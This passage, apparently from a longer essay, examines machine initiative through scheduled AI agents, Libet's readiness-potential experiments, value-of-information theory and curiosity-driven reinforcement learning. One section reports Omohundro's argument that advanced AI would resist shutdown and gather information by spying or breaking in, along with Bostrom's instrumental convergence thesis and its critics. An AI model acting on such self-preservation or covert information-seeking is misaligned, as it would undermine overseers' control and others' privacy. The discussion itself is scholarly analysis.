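| OpenClaw's proactive check | A timer, normally every 30 minutes | Checks whether anything needs attention | Set up the program, which creates the check |
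| Gemini Spark | A time or condition the user chose | Carries out the scheduled task | Turn Spark on, choose apps, describe the task |

These descriptions come mostly from the makers, who have good reason to pick examples in which the unrequested help was welcome. That matters a great deal for judging whether the assistants are good, but much less for the starting step, since nobody doubts that a timer can start a program. If the step means that a person must trigger each run, these products refute it. Its defenders must instead make the weaker claim that a person did something earlier to make the run possible.

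### Libet's clock

The old argument contrasts machines with people, who supposedly start their own actions by willing them. The best-known attempt to observe this is an experiment that the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Volunteers watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

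Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that earlier researchers had discovered before voluntary movements. It is too faint to see clearly in a single recording, so Libet's team averaged about 40 movements at a time. When volunteers reported no advance planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but they reported the wish to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet also had them use the clock to time a weak stimulus to the skin. They placed it about 50 milliseconds too early, so he thought the wish actually came closer to 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active.

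Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act well before the person is aware of it. He still left a role for consciousness, because he thought a person could veto the movement before it happened. If he was right, a conscious wish did not start the volunteers' wrist movements, and a test of initiative that requires one would exclude people as well as machines.

The experiment is an odd test of initiative in any case, because Libet told his volunteers to flick their wrists and let them choose only when. With Pulse it was almost the reverse, because the system chose what to research but ran at a set time.

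### Noise that crosses a threshold

Libet assumed that the start of the readiness potential marks the start of a decision. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene challenged this in 2012 with a model in which the build-up is mostly random. They described the activity that leads to a movement with an equation:

```
dx = (I − kx) dt + cξ √dt
The movement begins when x reaches a threshold.
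```

Here x is the level of activity and dx is its change over a short time dt. I is a steady push from the instruction to move at some point. The term kx is a leak, which drains activity faster the more of it there is. ξ is a new random number drawn at each moment, and c sets how large the random changes are. Without the noise, x would settle at I/k, where the push and the leak balance. Schurger and colleagues put this level below the threshold, so the instruction keeps the brain close to moving and a chance fluctuation determines when it moves.

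The model explains why a gradual build-up appears even if nothing has been decided when it begins. Suppose someone records the water level in a choppy harbour and keeps only the few seconds before each wave that tops the wall. The average of those recordings will rise smoothly towards the top of the wall, even though nothing planned the waves. Libet's averages involved the same selection, because he aligned his recordings to the movements that ended them.

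Schurger and colleagues also reasoned that if activity drifts up and down all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a signal to respond comes, and those responses should be quicker. To test this, they interrupted volunteers with a click at unpredictable moments and asked them to press a button as fast as possible. The fastest responses did follow a slow negative drift in voltage that began before the click.

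Later experiments have cast doubt on parts of both accounts. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) played a beep a few hundredths of a second after volunteers pressed a button, and found that the later the beep came, the later people reported having decided to press. People therefore partly reconstruct when a wish began, which makes Libet's figure of 200 milliseconds less reliable. Eoin Travers and colleagues (2020) tested the noise model by searching recordings of brain activity for build-ups that led to no movement, which should be common if the readiness potential is just drifting noise. They found many patterns that loosely resembled the readiness potential, but concluded that these were false positives and that the potential itself seemed to occur only just before people acted.

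It is also unclear how far this applies to decisions people care about. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) had volunteers choose between charities. In some trials the choice determined which charity received a $1,000 donation, and in others both received the same amount regardless. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was absent or nearly absent before the ones that did. Someone who decides to look up train tickets has a reason to, so that decision may have little in common with flicking a wrist.

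But the noise model is useful for the dispute about machines even if it is wrong about brains. A programmer could easily replace OpenClaw's 30-minute timer with the equation above, so that the agent woke at unpredictable moments, just as people start to move at unpredictable moments in the model. Nobody would conclude that the agent had acquired a will. An unpredictable internal trigger is therefore not enough for the kind of initiative Samuel denied to machines, yet if the model is right, some spontaneous human movements have nothing more than such a trigger.

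### What, when and whether

In 2008 the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed dividing intentional action into three decisions: what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it at all. Libet's task was almost entirely about when to act. The three decisions correspond closely to an action's content, its trigger and what could have stopped it. But Brass and Haggard meant decisions that a person makes, and a trigger can come from anywhere.

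Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) had people press a pedal at a moment of their choosing while a computer monitored their brain activity for the readiness potential, a build-up that precedes voluntary movement, and turned on a stop light when it detected one. People could still hold back after the build-up had begun, until about 200 milliseconds before the movement. This fits Libet's idea that people can cancel an action their brain has started to prepare, but here a light prompted them to stop, and the experiment does not show that the cancelling began in consciousness.

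When OpenClaw's timer starts a run, the agent does not choose the timing, but the model can end the run without messaging the user if it finds nothing worth reporting. What it looks at depends on the instructions. In the version from early 2026, the run goes ahead even if the checklist file is missing, and "the model decides what to do". In the newer version, the agent can also rewrite the job's private notes during a run, and so change what its next run starts from.

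Other controls on these agents lie outside the model. Some actions require the user's approval, and OpenAI pauses a scheduled task until the user gives it. A user can also pause a dot at any time. Being easy to stop makes a system more controllable, but it is a poor guide to where an action began. An employee who starts a project unasked has shown initiative even if her manager can cancel it that afternoon.

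Machines could also take over more of the decision about when to act. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An surveys research on assistants, such as smart glasses, that run continuously and must choose when to interrupt. Its central rule is that an assistant should step in only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected disruption. Under this rule, an assistant might remind a wearer about a prescription as they walk past a pharmacy, but not in the middle of a conversation. Sensors still supply the input, but the timing depends on the system's own estimate of how useful its help would be.

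Machines can in principle decide when to act, but one paper finds that researchers lack a good way to train them to choose the right time. Mobile health apps can learn when to send a message by varying the timing at random and measuring an established outcome, but developers don't yet have a comparable measure of whether a general assistant acted at a good time.

### Does needing a trigger disqualify a machine?

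One could argue that machines lack initiative because showing initiative means starting something, and a system that only responds to triggers never starts anything. A language model computes nothing until a program calls it, so on this view whatever prompted the call really started the action. The model is just as passive when a clock prompts the call instead of a user. A nightly research agent would be an elaborate version of the motion-sensitive light switch, which Chai and Railton mention as something that starts a fixed response to a stimulus and has hardly any agency.

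People act on triggers all the time. An alarm gets them out of bed, hunger sends them to the kitchen, and habit makes them reach for a phone. A scientist whose best idea came from an overheard remark still had the idea. If any trigger ruled out initiative, people would almost never have it, and perhaps never, since even a whim presumably has some cause in the brain. A light switch lacks initiative because its trigger determines everything it does, whereas a timer that starts a research agent leaves most of what the agent does next undetermined.

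Hunger comes from inside a person, whereas the clock is outside the model. But the clock is inside the agent if one counts the whole program. People also rely on outside triggers such as alarm clocks, and we still think that a woman who needs one to wake up can act on her own initiative that morning.

A better reason to think that people differ from these machines is that a living brain is active between triggers, even during sleep, so a worry can surface in the shower with no obvious prompt. Between runs, most always-on agents have only stored notes and a program waiting for the next event. This difference is real but not permanent. A loop that feeds a model's output back to it gives the model something to continue from at every moment, and companies let their agents sit idle mainly because of cost. If initiative required only continuous activity, developers could supply it by removing the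 pause.

OpenAI's engineers scheduled Pulse and OpenClaw's developers chose its 30-minute interval, whereas nobody installed hunger in people. A defender of the old argument can point to this difference, but people also set clocks for one another. A father who wakes his daughter at six for a swimming competition decides when her day begins, but she still swims the race herself. Nor does a person have to choose every wake-up time for an agent. Developers can give a model a tool for setting its own timers. If a website it needs is down when it finishes a run at midnight, the model might set a timer to check again at four.

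The defender will reply that the model set the timer only because people had given it a goal or trained it to pursue goals of that sort. That may well be right, but the reply is now about where the model's goals came from rather than what triggers its actions. It would apply equally if the model ran continuously without a timer, and it would not apply to a machine that somehow acquired its goals without people, even if a person started it every morning. The daughter and the agent now differ in where their goals came from, which is the subject of the source step, and in whether that makes the goals any less their own.

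The weaker version of the starting step, that some person acted earlier to make the run possible, is true of every assistant described here, but also of the daughter, whose parents made all her actions possible by having her. So it cannot show by itself that a human will lies behind what a machine finds out. For example, the clock that started ChatGPT on Seiler's behalf had nothing to do with Taiwan or trains.

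## How having a goal leads to seeking information

According to the asking step, once a clock or a message has started an agent, the goal that people gave it determines what it tries to find out. The instruction behind Seiler's trains is too vague to test this. When a goal is precise, decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose under uncertainty, can calculate which questions are worth asking by assigning a value to each one.

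### What a question is worth

Suppose a driverless van has to cross some hills by one of two roads. One road is open and the other is blocked, and the van's program puts the probability that road A is open at 0.6. Taking the open road scores 100 and taking the blocked one scores 0. If the van decides now, it should take road A, for an expected score of 60.

The van can also request a traffic report, which is right 80% of the time whichever road is open. Following the report gives an expected payoff of 80. The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding after an observation minus the expected payoff of deciding now, so this report is worth 20. The van should request it if it costs less than that.

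The whole gain comes from trips where the report changes which road the van takes. Over 100 trips like this one, a van without the report always takes road A and gets through on 60. With the report, the van wrongly switches to road B on 12 of those 60 trips but rightly switches on 32 of the 40 when road A is blocked, so it gets through on 80 in total.

Now suppose the probability that road A is open is 0.9. A report in favour of road B lowers this to about 0.69, which is still above one half. The van therefore takes road A with or without the report, so the report is worth nothing. In general, a report that is right 80% of the time has value only if the van's preferred road has less than an 80% chance of being open.

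The van's engineers gave it a payoff for getting through, included requesting a report among its possible actions, and wrote a program that picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The van therefore requests a report when doing so has the highest expected payoff, without anyone having to want it to.

An agent's goal, beliefs and abilities together determine what it tries to find out. For example, a van at 0.6 asks and a van at 0.9 does not, even though both have the same goal.

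### When free evidence helps

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof, which compares two quantities:

```
Deciding now:    max over a of [ Σ P(e) × U(a | e) ]
Deciding later:  Σ P(e) × [ max over a of U(a | e) ]
```

Here a is an action, e is a possible observation, and P(e) is the probability of e. U(a | e) is the expected payoff of a for someone who has observed e. The sums run over all possible observations. The two lines contain the same terms in a different order. Someone who decides now must pick one action for every possible observation, while someone who looks first can pick the best action for each. She can still pick the same action every time, so looking cannot leave her worse off on average. It leaves her better off on average if there is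 any chance that what she sees will change her decision.

Other people had the idea before Good. According to Skyrms, Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 article by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

Skyrms also shows that the result does not require an observation in the usual sense. It holds even if someone only thinks about a problem and hopes for an insight, as long as she trusts the process. Trusting it means that if she knew what probability she would end up with, she would adopt it now. So the argument covers an agent that stops to reason as well as one that runs a search.

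An ideal reasoner here revises her beliefs by the rules of probability, chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, and is certain beforehand that she will do both. To show why the certainty matters, Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is convinced that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, and that the worm will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner therefore has no reason to want the experiment. AI agents face a more realistic version of this problem when they open web pages that someone wrote to mislead them.

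The evidence must also be free. If the traffic report costs 25, the van should leave without it. Getting the evidence must also leave everything else unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Costello assures Abbott that he knows it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, but the test used up the match.

Sometimes knowing something makes a person worse off. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, but only if she does not know who the villain is, so she does better to avoid a free plot summary. One could reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. That defends the theorem, but only by treating the summary as removing one of her options, and the theorem assumes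 that getting information removes none.

Other people's reactions can make ignorance valuable too. A hostage is safer if he has not seen his captors' faces, since they may base their treatment of him on what he knows. Schwarz gives a stranger example, in which a psychologist correctly predicts which of two boxes a person would pick without guidance and puts a dollar in that one. The person then receives a note naming the box with the dollar, and he is 90% confident that the note is right. He can expect the full dollar if he leaves the note unread, but only 90 cents if he reads it, because he will then follow it.

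The theorem also depends on a particular account of rational choice. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of having done them would be. Skyrms tests it on Newcomb's problem, in which a chooser may take either a closed box alone or both the box and a visible $1,000. The experimenter predicts choices fairly accurately, and she has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the chooser would take it alone. If she now offers a free peek inside, an evidential decision theorist will presumably refuse. Whatever he saw, he would then take both boxes, which would be evidence that the closed one is empty.

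Most of these exceptions are rare, except that getting information almost always takes time or other resources. None of them supports the view that a human wish must lie behind each inquiry. When an agent declines to look because getting the answer would take too many resources or provoke a rival, its goal and beliefs explain the refusal just as they would have explained the search.

### Listening for the tiger

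The van makes one decision after at most one report. Most agents act many times, and what they do now affects what they will know later. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, how likely each action is to change the state, what the agent might observe afterwards, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation.

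Kaelbling and her colleagues (1998) explain the model with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a large reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates which door the tiger is behind 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the game continues.

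An agent with no idea where the tiger is would lose 45 points on average by opening a door, the average of winning 10 and losing 100, so it should listen. If it hears the tiger on the left, it is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 points on average, so it should listen again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, it is about 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door would gain about 6.7 points on average. If the second sound comes from the right, the agent again has no idea where the tiger is. Kaelbling and her colleagues found that the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, it should wait until the difference is five.

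When the agent starts out completely uncertain, a single sound is never enough to make it open a door. The first sound is valuable because it means the second can be decisive. Similarly, if the van is 90% sure of road A, one traffic report is worth nothing to it, but two independent reports are together worth 2.8, because it should switch to road B if both favour B. A system that valued each question separately would never start asking.

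The last moves of the game show how far ahead the agent has to look. With two moves left, the best plan starts with listening, however confident the agent already is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent's best final move would be to listen. It does at least as well by listening first and then opening a door, when it knows more.

This agent gets no reward for knowing where the tiger is, and it loses a point each time it listens. It listens only because doing so helps it choose the right door. (Researchers can also reward a machine simply for learning, which makes curiosity an end in itself.) Nobody has to program the rule about two sounds, because a planning algorithm derives it from the rewards and probabilities. The people who specified those may have had no idea how often the agent should listen.

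The agent can follow the finished policy without using probabilities, just by keeping count of how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The old argument is that a person's desire lies behind each discovery, but here a person only had to want the agent to score well. That is true even if, as a sceptic can fairly say, a counter does not want to know anything.

### A subgoal of almost any goal

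The van needs to know about roads and the other agent needs to know about a tiger, but some researchers think that advanced systems will seek information whatever their goals are. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

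Omohundro's favourite example was a robot that plays chess. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that such a robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also study its own workings closely before rewriting its code, since a careless change could leave it with a different goal. This self-study is a kind of inquiry, but his list did not include information in general. That appears in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), in which the robot seeks money for chess books and tutors, and such systems acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors".

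In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some subgoals would make success more likely for a wide range of end goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He counted gaining information among these subgoals, but claimed only that agents will value "many kinds" of it. As in Good's theorem, the reason is that better-informed decisions are more likely to achieve the agent's goal.

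Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. He pointed out that most people would not say they have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves many of their goals. Similarly, an agent may look something up because the answer would help it reach a goal, without feeling any urge to know it.

An agent can have reason to keep seeking information even after it appears to have reached its goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications, then check again in case the first check was faulty. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

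An agent that has a goal but doesn't seek information would usually have a reason not to, and Bostrom gives several. Information takes time to gather and space to store. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may need to know little itself, and some agents have goals that involve not knowing certain things. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

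Critics of instrumental convergence have focused on power, since the thesis supports a well-known argument that advanced AI might disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help to achieve many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The same distinction applies to information, since most chess players would not read an opponent's private notes even if they could learn a great deal from them.

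Thorstad notes another weakness but does not pursue it. Arguments of this kind often assume that AI systems have goals and optimise them, roughly as the van does, and it is not obvious that real systems do. A language model usually looks things up without calculating what the answer is worth. Still, training that rewards finished tasks can make a model more likely to search when that would help, even if nobody rewards the searching itself. The model may then behave like the van without doing that calculation.

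Two other critics doubt how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim about power, but argues that one often cannot tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing something about its end goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that rationality would bias this agent towards certain choices, such as leaving less to chance and keeping its current desires, but a bias is much weaker than a rule that nearly every agent follows.

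The claim about information withstands these criticisms better than the claim about power, mainly because it rests on weaker assumptions. An agent can benefit from information if it has an open question whose answer might change what it does, and if it can find the answer without too much effort. This is true even of agents without vast ambitions. Tarsney's complaint still has some force here, because almost any agent can use some information, but hardly any particular fact is useful to almost every agent. The chess robot, for example, has no use for the dates when train tickets go on sale in Taiwan. Someone who knew only that a system was intelligent could therefore predict that it would look things up, but not which things it would look up.

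### What the goal leaves open

A request for a traffic report looks like a clear example of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise test for such intentions. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would no longer have a reason to take that action once some alternative was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. The paper describes a robot that has to get beans and work an espresso machine to fetch coffee. The robot intends both steps, because it could skip either one if that step were certain to happen anyway. By the same test, the van intends to get the report, since it would not send a request if the report were going to arrive anyway.

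Ward and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana" and told it that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and asked a riddle about a fruit that monkeys like. Nobody had instructed it to get the user to say "monkey", although the prompt made that step nearly explicit.

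The test can mislead when something else explains the change in behaviour. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, taken naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

A defender of Samuel could cite all of this, because it shows how a machine's inquiries could come from a goal that a person gave it. But the inquiries also depend on the machine's beliefs, which need not come from its makers. The van might have arrived at its figure of 0.6 by recording which road was open on earlier trips. Its next question would then depend partly on a history that no engineer chose or knew about.

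A loose instruction leaves out even the payoffs. The van's engineers specified that the open road was worth 100, but the model had to judge for itself how much Seiler would gain from learning when train tickets go on sale. The asking step is therefore strongest for narrow goals with exact payoffs, and it weakens as people give agents broader instructions that leave more to the agents' judgment.

If people give an agent a goal, and it is uncertain how to achieve that goal and can look things up, it will make its own inquiries without anyone having to want each one. The mathematics does not depend on where the goal comes from, so the van would request the same report if a chip fault had set its payoffs. The mathematics does assume that someone or something has already listed the possibilities. The van compares two roads and the other agent compares two doors, and neither can calculate the value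 of asking about a third road or door that its model leaves out. Some critics of machine agency object that real problems do not come with such a list.

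## Machines built to be curious

The driverless van and the agent that listens for the tiger seek information only as a means to something else. But since about 1990, researchers have built systems that get a reward for learning itself, which makes information a goal in its own right.

Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, which comes from a reward such as a prize or a salary, from intrinsic motivation, which comes from finding an activity interesting or enjoyable. Barto (2012) applies the distinction to machines in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary learning agent gets its reward from a task, such as the points in a game. A curious agent also computes a reward from its own predictions or memories. The learning procedure treats both rewards alike.

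### Three rewards for learning

Most curious agents include a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after each action. An intrinsic reward can measure how wrong the prediction was, how much the model has improved, or how far an observation has changed the agent's beliefs:

```
Prediction error:    r = (what happened − what the model predicted)²
Learning progress:   r = error before learning − error after learning
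Information gain:    r = Σ P(h | o) × log₂ [ P(h | o) / P(h) ]
```

Here r is the reward. In the last line, h is a hypothesis about the world and o is an observation. P(h) is the probability the agent gave to h before the observation, P(h | o) is the probability it gives afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The result is zero if the observation changes none of the probabilities. It is measured in bits, and one bit is how much someone learns by seeing how a fair coin landed.

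The van example shows how information gain differs from the value of information. If road A has a 0.6 chance of being open, a report that is right 80% of the time brings an expected gain of about 0.27 bits. If the chance is 0.9, the expected gain is only about 0.10 bits. A van rewarded for information would still have a reason to request the report in the second case, even though the answer could not change its route.

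### The noisy television

Suppose a curious agent can either explore a maze or watch a television that shows random static. Its model gets better at predicting the maze with each visit, but static has no pattern to learn.

| Visit | Error in the maze | Learning progress in the maze | Error on static | Learning progress on static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
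| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets 1.0 every time it looks at the television but only 0.1 for its fourth trip into the maze, so it learns to sit in front of the static. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets nothing from the television. It gets 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 from the maze, then less as it runs out of things to learn. Rewarding information gain also solves the problem in principle, because once the agent has concluded that the static is random, more static does not change its beliefs about how the television works.

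More training cannot remove the error in predicting random patterns. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a test world of 30 by 30 cells, where each visit to a cell in the right half shows a new random pattern of 200 pixels, each either off (0) or on (1). The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The error over the whole pattern, measured as Euclidean distance, is therefore √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

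The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed the problem in one of the first curious systems, which he had designed. It got a reward whenever its world model made a mistake. He expected it to move on from whatever it had learned to predict, but in a partly random world it would keep going back to the random parts. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he added a network that estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and made the reward depend on changes in that estimate. He tested the new system in a simulated world with 100 states, which responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on places where the model could still improve.

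### Playing games without a score

Learning progress proved hard to measure in more complicated worlds. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it, so they kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict. In their example, an agent that predicted raw pixels would keep being rewarded for watching leaves move in a breeze, because it could never predict where each leaf would be. Pathak and colleagues trained a network to compare the scenes before and after an action and work out which action the agent had taken. The leaves' movement doesn't help identify the action, so the network did not need to represent it. The agent's reward was its error in predicting this network's summary of the next scene.

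Pathak and colleagues tried the method on two video games. In a version of Doom, the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and it got no outside reward until it did. When agents started in a room about 270 steps from the vest, one without curiosity never learned to find it, while the curious one learned to every time. The curious agent still managed this when white noise covered 40% of its view. In Super Mario Bros., the agent got no reward from the game at all, yet it learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that it learned to survive because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It got no further because of a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

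In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues removed outside rewards from 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, since an agent can score well in some games just by staying alive. Agents that used Pathak's kind of summary still scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator.

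These scores reflect the design of the games as well as the agents' curiosity. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers are good at guiding players through a game with new experiences, so an agent that looks for novelty will often do what the designer wanted. In a few games, though, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. Human choices therefore influenced what the agents found, although nobody had told the agents what to look for.

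The team also built the noisy television into a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Pathak's method ignores things the agent doesn't affect, but these agents caused the changes themselves. The television drastically slowed their progress towards the goal of the maze, though some eventually learned to reach it.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried another way to avoid the problem. A network with fixed random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict the list. The second network predicts well for screens like those it has seen before and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The agent no longer has to predict what will happen next, which may be a matter of chance.

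They tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and may take hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent that learned only from the game's points averaged 2,497. With the novelty reward added, it averaged 8,152, while human players averaged 4,753. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen averaged only 400, because it ended up pacing between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could never tell whether one more step would take it through the door, which unintentionally created the same problem as a noisy television.

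Without points to guide them, agents that sought novelty consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They were much worse at anything that needed long-term planning. To finish the level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to reach, and the agents rarely stumbled on this strategy.

Researchers have since returned to learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a way to reward improvement in the model, inspired by evidence that people track their own learning progress when they explore.

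### Agents that set their own goals

The Mario agent follows its reward, but it never sets itself a target, such as reaching a certain ledge. Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it sets its own goals and pursues them for their own sake. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes autotelic learners as agents that "generate, select, and attempt to master self-defined goals". The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Cédric Colas and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a description paired with a function that scores how well the agent has achieved it. An autotelic agent has to come up with both. It can then use learning progress to choose what to practise, and set aside goals that it has mastered or that are still too hard.

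Colas and colleagues had built such an agent two years earlier. It moved around a simulated room of objects while a simulated partner described what it had done in short sentences. The agent adopted these sentences as goals and recombined their words into new goals. For example, after receiving sentences about growing animals and grasping plants, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant. It had learned that animals grow when they get food or water, so it tried both on plants, and with practice it brought mostly water. People had supplied the words and the objects, but nobody had given the agent the goal of growing a plant.

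Barto would expect goals like this to matter more than prediction. He thinks control played the larger part in the evolution of minds, and that prediction is useful because it helps with control. People can't control the weather, but a forecast lets them cancel a picnic. Schmidhuber thinks instead that agents learn to control things in order to predict better. Barto leaves the question to future research. On either view, a single general drive can produce a long series of particular goals.

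### Curiosity in active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, combines curiosity and practical goals in one quantity. The agent considers several plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, G:

```
G(plan) = − expected information gain
          − expected value of log P(o | preferences)
```

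The first term is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. The second represents the agent's preferences as probabilities, so an observation it likes, such as arriving on time, gets a high probability. Both terms have a minus sign, so a plan scores well if it is informative or leads to observations the agent prefers. A van of this kind might request a traffic report even when it was 90% sure of road A, because information improves a plan's score whether or not it affects the route.

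Some supporters present this curiosity as a consequence of a deeper principle, that living things keep their observations unsurprising. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley (2021) dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* They show that extending the principle to future observations in the most natural way discourages exploration. The agent is curious because of how theorists chose to define G. If so, active inference does not explain where curiosity comes from any better than the other rewards do, though it gives a clear rule for weighing curiosity against other goals.

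### Are language-model agents curious?

The agents that play Atari learn from scratch, with their networks changing as they play. A language model has usually finished training before anyone uses it. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents do not explore curiously but "stochastically", that is, at random. Schmidhuber is one of the authors. They propose five commitments, and would keep the word "curious" for systems that meet at least the first four:

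1. Predict the environment: the agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and not just what it will itself write.
2. Update from interaction: these predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. Act to learn: the agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. Retain the improvement: what it learned remains available after the original observations have left the prompt.
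5. Choose what to investigate: the agent decides for itself what is worth predicting.

They illustrate the difference with an agent that studies a new material. One version thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its prompt. A curious version predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, runs the one it expects to learn most from, and uses the result to revise its hypotheses and choose the next experiment.

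One argument against current agents starts from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers set in training, which stay the same while the agent works. Raising the randomness of the model's outputs, searching through many lines of reasoning or retrieving documents changes what goes into the model or which outputs the program selects, but not the model itself.

A model's predictions often improve as observations accumulate in its prompt, and some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this kind of learning could satisfy the first two commitments. They deny that it satisfies the third, because the agent still acts to finish its task and not to improve its predictions, or the fourth, because the improvement disappears along with the prompt. Coding agents already run commands and look at the results, but Amayuelas and colleagues consider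 such interaction necessary but not sufficient. They cite a finding by Leon Engländer and colleagues that agents discover useful information in their surroundings and then fail to act on it. Reinforcement learning does change a model's weights, but normally during training, which is too early to help an agent respond to something it has just seen.

The word "stochastically" is too strong. An agent that reads that train tickets sell out and then searches for the date they go on sale is not searching at random, because its second query depends on the result of the first. Fixed weights don't rule out a deliberate search for information either. The agent that listens for the tiger can follow a fixed policy and still listen exactly when it needs to know more. Amayuelas and colleagues do make clear that both agents look for information to accomplish something else. An agent that meets the third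 commitment would prefer the more informative of two actions even if both were equally good for its task.

They are also more careful later in the paper than in their main claim. For systems whose important computations happen inside a network, where nobody can easily inspect them, they conclude only that researchers have not demonstrated curiosity. That is a better description of ordinary language-model agents, since a model might have picked up some preference for informative actions in training. (Experiments that leave such agents without a task bear on this too.)

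Of the systems Amayuelas and colleagues discuss, AutoDiscovery, which found the pattern in Hazra's data about academics with doctorates, comes closest to the fifth commitment. A language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is, the program tests it on the data, and the model estimates again. The search gets a reward for large changes in belief, much as in the formula for information gain. AutoDiscovery therefore chose its question about doctorates because of what it might learn, not because Hazra wanted to know the answer. Amayuelas and colleagues think it still falls short because people supply the dataset. That standard is demanding, since most human scientists also work on data and problems that came from someone else.

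### Could written notes count as learning?

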